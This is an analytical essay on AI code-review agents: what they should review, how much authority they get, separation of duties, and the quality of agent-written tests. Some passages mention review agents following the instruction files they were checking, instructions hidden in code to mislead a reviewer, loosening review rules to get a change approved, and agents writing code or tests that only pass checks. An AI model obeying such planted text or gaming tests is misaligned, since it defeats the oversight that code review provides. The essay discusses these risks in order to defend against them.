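The specialists with tools were fully accurate 11 percentage points more often than the single agent, but used almost ten times as many tokens. On the other measures in the table, the single reviewers did as well or better. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the study didn't measure how many bugs each setup found. Yang and colleagues measured bug detection with much newer models and found that using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost 5.55 times as much. The prompt that encouraged exploration brought a larger improvement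 for far less money.

A team with one reviewer should therefore improve that reviewer's prompt before adding agents. A specialist agent makes most sense when a risk has its own detailed rules and concerns only some files, as security often does.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also used specialist reviewers, one each for security, performance, design and logic. They left out a test reviewer because they expected it to mostly report missing coverage in files outside the diff, for which the study had no CodeHealth score. They also left out an intent reviewer, which would check whether a change does what its description promises, because the fix agent couldn't add missing functionality that nobody had specified. Both reasons come from the experiment's design and don't apply to a team whose findings go to a person. The shipping function is already a reason to check intent, but whether tests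 belong in scope depends on other evidence.

### Code alone or code and specification

Without a specification, a reviewer can only judge whether code is consistent with itself and with common practice. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found nearly twice as many bugs when it had the rule the code was supposed to follow.

*SGCR* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general kind of specification at the Chinese company HiThink Research. Experienced developers wrote 140 rules for Java code, covering coding standards, security, performance and business logic. One part of the review system checks code directly against the rules. Another looks for problems without seeing the rules, then retrieves the relevant rules to check each suspected problem. The researchers added this second part because a model with a checklist may focus too narrowly on it and miss problems, including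 some that the rules cover.

In a trial with 200 participants on a live project, developers adopted 42% of the system's suggestions (117 of 279), compared with 22% (55 of 248) from the same model without the rules. The paper's headline figure, a 90.9% improvement, is the relative difference between those percentages. The adoption rate was 37% with only the direct check and 29% with only the second route.

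These adoption figures, like the acceptance rates that companies publish, leave out the defects that the reviewer missed. Developers may accept a comment more readily when it cites a company rule, even if the rule doesn't matter in that case. The full system also ran several copies of the model and merged their answers, so the rules may not account for the whole gain. Developers who gave feedback liked being able to trace a comment to a rule, but worried about the work of keeping the rules up to date.

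A reviewer needs the original request as well as general rules, because a rule like "validate all input" can't be used to check whether free shipping starts at the right order total. The pull request's description is a poor substitute for the request, since an author agent that misread the task may have written the description too. Yang and colleagues found cases in which review agents relied on misleading descriptions or code comments.

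### Every problem or only what other checks cannot settle

A review agent may leave a great many comments if nothing limits what it can comment on. In *OpenCodeReview*, one Claude Code setup left 4,580 comments on 200 pull requests, or about 23 on each. Many possible comments concern matters that a linter can settle with very little compute. Trębacz and colleagues argue that even a correct comment about style can do net harm, such as one pointing out a typo in someone's private research notebook.

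Even if other tools handle such matters, the reviewer still has most of its work to do. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that static analysis, which checks code without running it, can detect at most 16% of the problems that human reviewers find. A team can also combine static analysis with an automated reviewer. In October 2025, GitHub announced that Copilot's reviews would include results from the security scanner CodeQL and from linters.

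Exclusions need care, though. Before its agents see a diff, Cloudflare removes lock files (which record the exact versions of a project's dependencies) and most generated code. But it keeps database migrations, which tools often mark as generated, because they change how a product stores its data.

The independent researcher Zietsman (2026) proposes a much narrower role for AI review. A team would first write executable specifications, such as "Given an order of exactly 100 euros, when the customer checks out, then shipping costs 0." Deterministic checks would then test the code against them and reject the faulty shipping function before any reviewer read it. AI review would deal with what remains. Zietsman sorts the defects that specifications don't catch into five groups:

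| Defect | Example | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could have specified the right behaviour but didn't | A forgotten boundary value | Better specifications |
| A full specification would cost too much | Rare combinations of inputs | Tests that generate many inputs, perhaps with a sufficiently different AI reviewer |
| The fault depends on the running system | A clash between two simultaneous requests | Monitoring and load tests |
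| The code works but damages the structure | A half-finished move to a new design | Automatic rules where someone can state them, AI review for the rest |
| The specification is wrong | A feature that doesn't meet users' needs | User testing and feedback |

The main job left for AI review is therefore to find structural problems: departures from unwritten design decisions, half-finished migrations, and abstractions that no longer have a use. A person would make the decisions, with advice from the agent.

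Zietsman says that the classification is untested. It also relies on AI reviewers to assess design, which they don't seem to do especially well. Cloudflare lists architecture first among its AI reviewers' weaknesses, because they lack information about why engineers designed a system as they did. In the c-CRAB tests, the tools commented on design less than people did.

The proposal is hardest to apply to a project with no written specification. The web shop has only its owner's one-sentence request, and a reviewer that looks only at structure would ignore `total > 100`. In such a project, many ordinary bugs belong to Zietsman's first group, and nothing else would catch them. A reviewer can catch some of them without a specification. In one of Zietsman's own small experiments, Claude caught all five textbook boundary errors this way.

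He proposes writing the missing specifications, which he argues language models have made much easier. He cites a study at BMW in which a model turned a ticket into test scenarios in under five minutes, often saving a full day of a developer's time per feature. People still have to check that the scenarios describe what they want, and an old project may need thousands of them. Until they exist, it makes more sense to narrow the reviewer's scope gradually, dropping a kind of problem only when a deterministic check covers it. The reviewer can look for the intended behaviour in the request, the documentation and the code that calls the changed function. If these sources conflict, it should ask a question instead of reporting a defect.

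### Agent instruction files

Deterministic checks cannot settle whether some changes are right. Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md tell coding agents how to work in a project, so one careless line can affect many later changes, but no compiler can detect an outdated or unnecessary instruction. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular repositories. About 72% received no substantive review of the instructions. In 69% of cases the file was part of a larger change, and reviewers often discussed the rest and ignored the instructions.

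Human and AI reviewers commented on different things. Formatting and structure made up 19% of AI comments and 3% of human comments, while missing content made up 5% of AI comments and 25% of human comments. People were also much more likely to ask whether a rule was out of date or should exist at all.

The researchers then had three agents review 446 of the pull requests with the full repository available. Codex reported 1.3% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they reported 6.9%. They did somewhat better on claims that an agent can check, such as whether a command works, but almost never questioned whether a rule was worth having.

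Yang, He and Zhou attribute this to a structural blind spot, but their experiment can't show that. They used each product's built-in review function, and a prompt written for instruction files might do much better. About a third of the human concerns were requests for more content, which a second reviewer might not have made. Still, a team that relies on a standard review agent should assume that it gives these files almost no protection. The agent may even load the file under review as its own instructions. In several cases, the agents followed the rules they were supposed to check.

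The researchers suggest an agent should handle formatting, broken links and simple factual errors itself, and pass questions of judgement to a maintainer after collecting the relevant background. Cloudflare's instruction-file reviewer has a fairly narrow task of this kind, mainly checking whether a major change, such as a new test framework, has left the instructions out of date.

### A sample scope statement for a payments service

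The following statement is for an imaginary payments service that already runs every automatic check the statement mentions. A team without one of those checks should move that item to the list of things to report. Whether the agent should also audit tests and whether it can block a merge are separate decisions.

> Read the ticket, the payment rules and the diff, and search the repository for code that the change affects. Check the pull request's description against the ticket, because the author agent may have written it.
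>
> Report the problems below if this change introduces or exposes them, and name the input or sequence of events that triggers each one:
>
> - behaviour that contradicts the ticket or a payment rule (quote the sentence)
> - a charge, refund or payout that could happen twice, fail to happen, or have the wrong amount or currency, including after a timeout or retry
> - a way for someone to see or move another customer's money
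> - card numbers or passwords in logs or error messages
> - code elsewhere in the repository that this change breaks
>
> Leave these to other checks:
>
> - formatting, naming and unused code (linter)
> - type errors (compiler)
> - dependencies with known vulnerabilities (dependency scanner)
> - imports that cross forbidden module boundaries (dependency rules)
>
> Skip generated code, but always review database migrations.
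>
> Pass these to a person, with a specific question:
>
> - a case that the ticket and the payment rules don't cover, or on which they disagree, such as whether a partial refund includes the card fee
> - any change to the payment rules, to AGENTS.md or to this statement
> - a change to an interface that other services use, if you can't see their code
> - a suspected timing problem that you can't reproduce
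> - a departure from the existing design, or a migration that the change leaves half-finished

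## What should the reviewer be allowed to decide?

A review agent can be allowed to comment on a change, block it, edit it, approve it or merge it. The harm from a mistake depends on which of these the agent can do, so a team should consider the agent's error rates before letting it do more than comment.

### Five levels of authority

| The agent may | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
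| Comment | Nobody gets a warning, but whoever decides on the merge may still spot the defect | Someone spends a few minutes reading and dismissing the comment |
| Block the merge | The same as for a comment | A sound change waits until someone overrides the block |
| Edit the code | The defect stays in the code | The agent changes correct code and may break it |
| Approve | The defect passes a check that a person might otherwise have made | A person has to review the change after all |
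| Merge | The defect enters the shared code without anyone else having to act | A sound change waits for someone to merge it by hand |

Letting an agent block changes makes its false alarms more harmful but not its misses. Letting it approve changes mainly makes its misses more harmful. An agent that reports few problems but is usually right can therefore be a good blocker even if it misses most defects, but an agent that approves changes needs high recall. Even Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study by Yang and colleagues, missed 28% of the known bugs.

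An agent that edits code becomes one of its authors, so someone else should review the result. If a repository automatically merges changes that meet every requirement, an agent that gives the last required approval is in effect merging the change.

### What GitHub's and Anthropic's reviewers can do

Copilot's approval of a pull request counts like a colleague's only if an administrator allows it. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can allow this for an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub cancels the approval.

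A pull request can change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it, so a developer could loosen them to get the request approved. A team that lets Copilot approve pull requests should exclude the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve.

Anthropic's reviewer neither approves nor blocks changes. When Anthropic launched the reviewer, it described approval as "still a human call", and the reviewer's entry in GitHub's list of automatic checks always ends with a neutral result. A team can block changes with its own script that reads the number of findings at each severity, which Anthropic provides in machine-readable form. The script also has to handle reviews that crash or time out. These still end with a neutral result and have no findings, so a script that checks only for serious findings could let the change through.

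Anthropic and GitHub both let developers turn a review comment into an edit. According to Anthropic's training material, a developer can tag Claude on a comment to have it push a fix, and the pull request records both the request and the change. On GitHub, a developer can pass a comment to Copilot's author agent and choose whether the fix goes into the same pull request or a new one. Cloudflare's coordinator can approve and block changes, so it has more authority than either company's reviewer has by default.

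### When is blocking worth the cost?

Suppose that blocking a sound change costs 1 hour and that a defect costs 20 hours if it escapes. Let p be the probability that a change is defective, given what the reviewer reported. Blocking the change then costs (1 − p) × 1 hours on average, and letting it through costs p × 20. Blocking is cheaper if

20p > 1 − p, that is, if p > 1/21, or about 4.8%.

More generally, if a wrongful block costs W and an escaped defect costs E, the threshold is W / (W + E).

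By this rule, even a mediocre reviewer should block changes. In the worked case of 200 changes, the agent reported a defect in 39 and was right about 12, so p was 31%. Blocking all 39 would waste 27 hours and save 240 hours.

But under the rule, a team would also block the 161 changes in which the agent found nothing, because eight of them (5.0%) were defective, which is just above the threshold. The team would then be blocking all 200 changes and wouldn't need a reviewer. The calculation wrongly assumes that every block on a defective change saves 20 hours. A block saves that time only if someone then finds and fixes the defect, and a block without a finding doesn't tell them what to look for.

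If s is the share of defective changes that someone fixes because of the block, the threshold becomes W / (W + sE). s is lower if a later test or a human reviewer would have caught some of the defects anyway, or if developers stop heeding the reviewer. Suppose developers have seen so many wrongful blocks that they fix only one in ten of the real defects and ask a colleague to override the rest. Each wrongful block still wastes an hour, because they have to find a colleague with the right to override it. The threshold is now 1/3, and the agent in the worked case, at 31%, is below it, wasting 27 hours to save 24.

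The time lost to a mistake also varies from one change to another. Wrongly blocking an urgent repair during an outage can lose a team far more than an hour. A confusing log message may take only an hour to fix later, which raises the original threshold to 1/2, while a payment that goes out twice may take 200 hours to sort out, which lowers it to 1/201. A team therefore has good reason to block by severity. GitHub gives an example of a merge gate that stops changes for errors and warnings but not for notes. Without a limit like this, an agent that comments as much as Claude Opus 5 would stop nearly every change.

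### Do two sessions of one model count as two parties?

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In many companies, for example, the person who requests a payment isn't allowed to approve it. In software, it protects against both mistakes and abuse. An author who has misread "100 euros or more" as "more than 100 euros" will probably think that `total > 100` is correct. A dishonest author who plants a back door knows what the code does and will approve it anyway.

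Whether two sessions of one model count as two parties depends on whether the team wants to catch mistakes or prevent abuse. A fresh session may catch some mistakes because it hasn't seen the author agent's reasoning, but it has had the same training and may misread the task in the same way. Preventing abuse depends on who controls the sessions. If one developer starts both, writes both prompts and can edit the reviewer's instructions, the two sessions are one party. The same would be true of two models from different companies if one developer controlled both.

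GitHub has applied this principle to automation for years. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that stops users from getting their own changes approved by an automated workflow, though it left such approvals allowed by default. Similarly, GitHub in effect treats an author agent and the person who gave it the task as one party. According to *Review output from Copilot*, someone who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it too.

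It is less clear whether the other reviewer can be Copilot itself. GitHub's announcement of Copilot approvals makes no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. GitHub says that, by default, Copilot's author agent also gets a "second opinion" from Copilot code review before it finishes, and tries to fix whatever the review finds. If Copilot then approves the pull request, the same product has written the change and reviewed it twice. A team that wants two parties involved should require a person to approve these pull requests.

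### What formal rules require

The US standards institute NIST includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). A minor release in August 2025 did not change AC-5. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, the control requires an organisation to document which duties of individuals need separating, and to define access permissions that support the separation. It doesn't mention code review, so each organisation has to decide whether writing and approving code are among those duties.

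The guidance for AC-5 describes its purpose as reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", and recommends dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". If one person controls both the author agent and the review agent, that person can still do harm without an accomplice, so giving the agents different roles does not achieve this purpose. The guidance also tells organisations to enforce the separation through account management and access control, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* shows. The author agent's account should therefore lack permission to approve the agent's own work, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough.

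SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, distinguishes people from automation more explicitly. Its October 2025 draft defines a "trusted person" as a human with the organisation's authority to propose and approve changes, and defines a "trusted robot" separately. Under those definitions, a model can't be either party to a review that requires two trusted persons, however many sessions it runs in. A project claiming a SLSA level has to follow the published specification, which may differ from the draft. Companies that handle payment cards also need to check the current text of PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which has its own requirements for code review.

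### Should a person still have to approve?

Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring a person's approval for routine changes. He argues that agents can meet each of the main goals of review, such as finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge within the team, at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and the queue grows as agents write more code. In his view, people who can't keep up approve whatever looks right and passes the tests, so the review only appears to be a check. He would have an independent agent review the code and a person read a summary. The person would step in only if the agents are uncertain or the change exceeds a risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

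In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) also want agents to do much of the work. The agents would describe a change, estimate its risk, run it and suggest fixes, but a human reviewer would approve or reject every pull request. One reason is that agents' errors can compound. In their example, an agent mistakes a change to access permissions for routine business logic and describes it misleadingly, so the system suggests a reviewer without security expertise, who overlooks a vulnerability. A person can prevent this by correcting the description at the start. They also want people to remain accountable for the code and keep understanding it.

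Both sides want people to approve high-risk changes and disagree only about routine ones, so it matters who decides which changes are routine. Monperrus would leave this partly to the agents. If an agent then mistook a permissions change for a routine one, no person would review it, though a person might have noticed the mistake. Monperrus concedes that a model may approve a change where a person would admit to being unsure, and that no defence fully stops an attacker from hiding instructions to the reviewer in the code. A fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every change to payment code, avoids relying on the agent's judgement.

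Monperrus presents no new data. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues for agents to resolve, which tests how well they write code, not how well they review it. He leaves a comparison of agents and human reviewers on known defects to future research, and Yang and colleagues have since supplied part of it. They found that Claude Opus 5 caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed but overlooked a fifth of those they had caught. A team therefore gains a lot by adding the agent, but would miss some bugs if it relied on the agent alone.

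Monperrus answers the objection that nobody would be accountable for an agent's approval by arguing that tests and security scanners already work without a named person responsible for each result. But those tools block changes or raise warnings. A change that passes them can still go to a reviewer, whereas an agent's approval may be the last check.

The case for keeping a human reviewer has its own weaknesses. Kamalı and colleagues themselves cite a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the code. They also cite research in which reviewers with AI help found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones. They have not tested their proposed framework, so it isn't known whether it would make human reviewers more effective.

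### How people review agent-written code

Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in reviewing agent-written pull requests about as often as human-written ones from the same projects (30.1% of 9,616 and 30.8% of 5,574, respectively). These participation rates don't show the difference we would expect if Monperrus is right that people approve agent-written code with little scrutiny.

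Human reviewers commented less on the agents' code. On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones.

That gap gives Monperrus only slight support, because the study didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and the remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as detailed criticism. The figures are also a problem for Kamalı and colleagues, because about 70% of both kinds of pull request had no visible human review. Unless maintainers read many of these without leaving a record, requiring a human reviewer for every change would put a new burden on these projects.

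Agent-written code often repeats what a project already contains, so someone who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in *More Code, Less Reuse*. For each of 617 pull requests to a project called crewAI, they compared the new functions with the existing ones and recorded the similarity of the closest match, where 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

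Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in human comments on 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Comments on agent-written code were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on human-written code. They suggest that AI code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

Their data can't show that, because they measured repetition in one project and tone across many, and they didn't check whether reviewers pointed out the repeated code. Reviewers may be calmer because there is little point in getting angry with a program. Instructions to agents could also explain part of the difference, since an emotion classifier would probably label a comment like "@copilot fix the tests" as neutral. Both studies used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev.

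Neither study counted the defects that people caught or missed, so neither can show how much protection a team would lose by dropping human approval.

### Which changes are worth a person's time?

A rough calculation can still show where a person's approval is likely to be worth the time. In the worked case, 5% of the changes with a clean review are defective. If each escaped defect takes up 20 hours, that averages about an hour per change. If a person would catch half of the remaining defects, human review saves about 30 minutes per change, so it is worth doing if it takes less time than that.

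If the same agent reviews routine changes of which only 1% are defective, the risk after a clean review is about 0.5%. A person who catches half of the remaining defects then saves only about 3 minutes per change. Few people could read and understand a change that quickly, so Monperrus may well be right about changes like these. The assumption that a person catches half of the defects is a guess. If reviewers only glance at changes that an agent has already passed, they will catch fewer, and their approval will be worth less in both cases.

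GitHub's file-path setting lets a team decide in advance where Copilot's approval is enough. But a file's location is only a rough guide to risk. The web shop's shipping function could be in a folder of minor helper functions, even though a mistake in it overcharges customers.

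## Should the reviewer check tests as well as source code?

A passing test suite is evidence that code is correct only if the suite would have failed on incorrect code. In the worked case, 20 of 200 changes were defective. If the tests catch 16 of those 20 and pass every sound change, 184 changes pass, of which 4 are defective. A pass then lowers the risk of a defect from 10% to 2.2%. If the tests catch none of the 20, all 200 changes pass and the risk stays at 10%. The developer sees the same passing result in both cases, so a human or automated reviewer can tell which case applies only by examining the tests.

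### The case for checking tests

Suppose the author agent, which wrote both the shipping function and its test, had also tested an order of exactly 100 euros. If it had misread "100 euros or more" as "more than 100 euros", it would probably have written `assert shipping_fee(100) == 5`. That test would pass, but it would be worse than no test, because it would fail when someone later corrected `>` to `>=`, and an author agent that trusts the tests might then undo the correction.

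Experiments have produced the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model wrote a test that expected "false" when it saw a buggy function, and one that expected "true" when it saw the correct version. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of asking a model to write tests from the code. An agent that writes the code before the tests risks this mistake whenever its code has a bug.

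Tests can also make a misreading easier to spot. The line `shipping_fee(100) == 5` contradicts the owner's request more plainly than `total > 100` does, because it gives a specific order total and fee.

### The case against

A reviewer that looks for missing tests will always find some, because a test suite can always be larger. A comment such as "consider adding tests for edge cases" takes up the author's time without identifying a defect. The tools in the c-CRAB study commented on tests more than people did, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues left out a test reviewer partly because they expected it to report mostly missing coverage.

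Such requests can easily waste more time than they save. If one request in 20 prevents a real bug, OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment, with the same figures as before, gives an average net loss of 11.5 minutes per request.

Reading tests may also distract the reviewer from the source code, though the evidence is weak. The longest prompt in Kumar's experiment included outlines of tests and made reviews worse, but it also included other material.

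The best argument against test review is that deterministic tools can do much of it. A coverage tool lists the changed lines that no test ran, and a linter can flag a test without an assertion. Mutation testing makes small deliberate faults in the code and counts how many the tests catch. In the shipping function, it would change `>` to `>=`, and both tests would still pass because neither checks the boundary.

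But the mutation tool can't determine which operator is right. If the author agent responds by adding `shipping_fee(100) == 5`, the tool stops reporting the gap, and the misreading is now part of the test suite. Someone still has to compare the expected values with the request, which is a good job for a review agent, unlike asking for more tests in general.

### How people review tests

Human reviewers have long paid less attention to tests than to source code. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 300,000 reviews from three open-source projects (Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt) and interviewed 12 developers. When a change contained both source and test files, the odds that a source file received a comment were 1.9 times the odds for a test file, even though test files were as prone to defects as other code files. When a change contained only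 tests, reviewers discussed them about as readily as source code.

The interviewed developers said they often lacked the context to judge a test and found it hard to move between a test and the code it checks. Many downloaded the change and ran it to see what the tests did.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on 68,892 pull requests from six large GitHub projects. In pull requests with both source and test files, reviewers commented on 36% of the source files and 27% of the test files. Reviewers commented first on source code 74% of the time. Of the 770 comments on tests that the study classified, 55% suggested improvements, such as a better name or a shared helper, while only 5.5% reported a defect.

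After each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run the tests automatically on every pull request, the median number of comments per test file fell to zero for pull requests that involved tests. This means at least half of these pull requests had no comments on their tests, though the others may have had some. The fall was clear in Pandas and Spark, while Flink, VS Code and TensorFlow were already at or near zero. The study had no comparison group of projects that didn't adopt the service, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

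Human reviewers might understandably skip tests that have just passed, so an agent that reads them could find bad tests that people miss. A team that scores its agent against old human comments may not notice this benefit, because those comments rarely point out a bad test.

### Do agents write tests that check anything?

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined the test oracles in 33,596 agent-written pull requests, the same number that Duma and colleagues studied from popular projects. They collected 86,156 test-file patches, each containing one pull request's changes to one test file. A program searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the patches by the strongest check it found.

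A check counted as strong if it compared a result with an expected value, as in `assert shipping_fee(150) == 0`, or looked for a particular error. It counted as weak if it only confirmed that a result existed, as in `assert shipping_fee(150) is not None`. By this measure, 80.2% of the patches had weak checks or none.

Some of the four in five agent-written tests counted as weak may still be useful. When an agent renames a function and updates the name in a test file, the added lines may contain no assertion even though the file contains many. The program also counted plain true-or-false assertions as weak, although they can be all a test needs when the function returns true or false.

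New test files can be judged more fairly because the patch contains the whole file. The share of these files with strong oracles ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the 80.2% figure depends heavily on an early version of one product.

Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests were all weak, compared with 59.7% of those that combined several kinds of strong check. However, the pull requests with strong checks were much larger, and after adjustment for size, agent, project popularity and other factors, they were more likely to be merged.

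*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study covered 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories, and 18,375 of those pull requests showed signs of an agent's involvement. Tests added with agent support more often had an oracle than tests that people added in the same repository (odds ratio 1.71). In the raw figures, 6.4% of the agent-supported tests had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of the human ones.

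The two studies measured different things:

| | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they examined | Lines added to a test file | Whole test methods that a pull request added |
| What they counted | Strong checks, as opposed to weak or missing ones | Any assertion, check on a mock or expected error |
| Comparison | One agent with another | Agent-supported and human tests in the same repository |
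| Languages | Many, including Python, TypeScript and Java | Java |
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | January 2025 to April 2026 |
| Projects | At least 100 stars | Median of 3 stars |

The second row matters most. A test that checks only that the shipping fee "is not None" has an oracle under the Java study's definition, but only a weak one under the other. So agents may nearly always write an assertion, but often a weak one. Banik and colleagues had no human comparison, so we can't conclude from their 80.2% that agents do worse than people.

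The odds ratio of 1.71 could partly reflect a difference in style. Milanese and colleagues counted only assertions inside the test itself, and human-written tests more often call a separate helper function (24.8% against 20.6%), which may contain the assertion. Neither study ran the tests on faulty code, so neither shows how many bugs the tests would catch.

### Tests that replace the real code

A test can have a strong assertion and still check very little if it uses mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of the program. Suppose a test of the web shop's checkout replaces the shipping function with a mock that always returns 0, then checks that an order of 100 euros costs 100 euros. The test passes whether the real function contains `>` or `>=`.

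*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) counted mocks in 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. Agents added mocks in 36% of their commits that changed tests, compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests.

Much of this gap disappears when agents and others are compared within the same repositories. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a difference the researchers call negligible. In those with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a difference they call small. Agents may do more of their work in projects where everyone uses mocks.

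Despite its title, the study also can't show that agents use too many mocks. It detected mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock" or "fake", without checking whether each one was necessary. Mocking a payment provider is sensible because it keeps the test from charging a real card, but mocking the function that the pull request changes is usually a mistake. A reviewer can distinguish these cases by reading the test, but not by counting mocks.

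### Tests that never reach the change

Many agent-written tests don't run the code the agent just changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) began with 4,882 pull requests in Java and Python. Only 49.6% of those that changed source code also changed tests. The study ran the test suite with and without the agent's test changes for each merged pull request whose project it could build.

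| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Pull requests with test changes that ran more of the changed lines | 35.9% (23 of 64) | 22.5% (136 of 605) |
| Changed lines in error-handling blocks that no test ran | 86.0% | 81.0% |

The low figures in the second row have different causes. In Java, existing tests often ran every changed line already, so there was nothing to gain. In Python, about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain added tests, but these exercised other code. For error handling, the Python figure is more reliable because it comes from 1,356 lines, while the Java figure comes from only 43.

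These gaps aren't necessarily worse than the ones people leave. Milanese and colleagues found no significant difference in how much of the new source code the tests ran, which was 51.3% in agent-supported pull requests and 48.1% in human ones. They did find a significant difference in pull requests that changed only tests, where the tests covered 44.5% of the classes they touched in agent-supported pull requests and 55.6% in human ones. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs confirmation.

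High coverage wouldn't show that the tests are good either. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley et al., 2026) reports that three popular agents achieved much higher coverage than human-written suites, but largely because they wrote more tests, and that quality fell sharply as projects grew. Coverage is also the easiest of these measures to automate. To find out whether tests reach the changed lines, a team should run a coverage tool and give the reviewer the result, because a model that estimates coverage by reading is slower and less reliable.

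### Tests that still pass but have stopped checking

A change to the source code can make an old test pointless without making it fail. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a Java library that processes web pages. A developer changed how the library indents its output. One existing test removed all line breaks before comparing the output with the expected text, so it passed before and after the change without checking the new layout. The developer rewrote the test to compare the formatted text.

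To see whether agents would notice such cases, the researchers took 314 real code changes from ten Java projects and removed the developers' test changes. They asked seven combinations of agent and model, such as Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to update the tests. They compared the tests each agent changed with those the developers had changed, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The average F1 score was 60% for tests that failed after the code change, 53% for places that needed new tests, and 36% for stale tests that still passed.

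In the jsoup case, the three agents that the researchers studied in detail repaired every failing test but did not update the stale one. Codex, the only one of the three to add a test, ran the suite, fixed what failed, and stopped when everything passed and coverage was adequate. This process does not flag a stale test that still passes. The agents left the stale test unchanged even though the prompt told them that tests might be outdated and that passing was not enough.

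The scores may understate how well the agents did, since developers can update tests in more than one reasonable way. Agents also do much better at a related task. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), the leading agents succeeded in about 74% of test updates, where success means that the tests pass on the new code and fail on the old. That requirement is useful for any new test of changed behaviour. A practitioner quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) similarly says that the test should fail if you revert the implementation. But this is only a minimum, since the shipping test meets it (the old code charges 5 euros for an order of 150) and still misses the bug at 100.

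### One reviewer, a separate test reviewer or a separate test writer?

Having one agent review the source code and the tests together takes the least work, because judging a test requires the request and the code it exercises, which the agent has to read anyway. An agent with search tools can also move between the two more easily than the developers Spadini and colleagues interviewed. People tend to treat tests as an afterthought. It isn't clear that models do the same, but a team can guard against the risk by giving the reviewer a separate step for tests, with a specific question such as "Which sentence in the request supports this expected value?"

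A separate test reviewer would focus entirely on tests, but it would have to read much of the same material as the general reviewer. There is little evidence that the benefit justifies the extra reading. Cloudflare's seven specialist reviewers don't include one for tests, and the specialists that Li and colleagues evaluated cost far more than a single agent, with mixed results. When a pull request changes only tests, a general reviewer can already focus on them.

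*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, in which one agent writes the code and another tests it. The tester writes its own tests from the specification, runs them on the compiled code, and decides when the code is ready to submit. The coder receives written comments and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves, so it is harder for it to write code that works only on the tested inputs.

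The third arrangement goes further by hiding the new code from the test writer. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a test agent sees only the reported issue and the old version of the project. It writes a test, and the system confirms that the test runs and fails on the old code. A second agent then repairs the code but can't alter the test. For the web shop, an agent that had read only "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free" would quite likely test an order of exactly 100 euros and expect a fee of 0. The faulty function would fail that test before any reviewer read the code.

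*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* provides some experimental support for this approach. A model first described the intended behaviour, then wrote tests from that description instead of from the code. These tests were markedly better at exposing bugs, and not many more of them required invented behaviour.

Some experienced developers recommend having the agent that wrote the code also write its tests. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* asks for both in the same session, because the model then writes better tests and almost always finds problems in its own work. This claim rests on personal experience rather than measurement, but it is plausible. An agent that has just written a retry loop has the loop in its context and can test it, while an agent that has read only the request may never test for retries. Writing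 tests also makes the agent that wrote the code go over it again, which could expose a slip such as a missing return value. It is much less likely to expose a misreading of the request, because the tests will be based on the same misreading.

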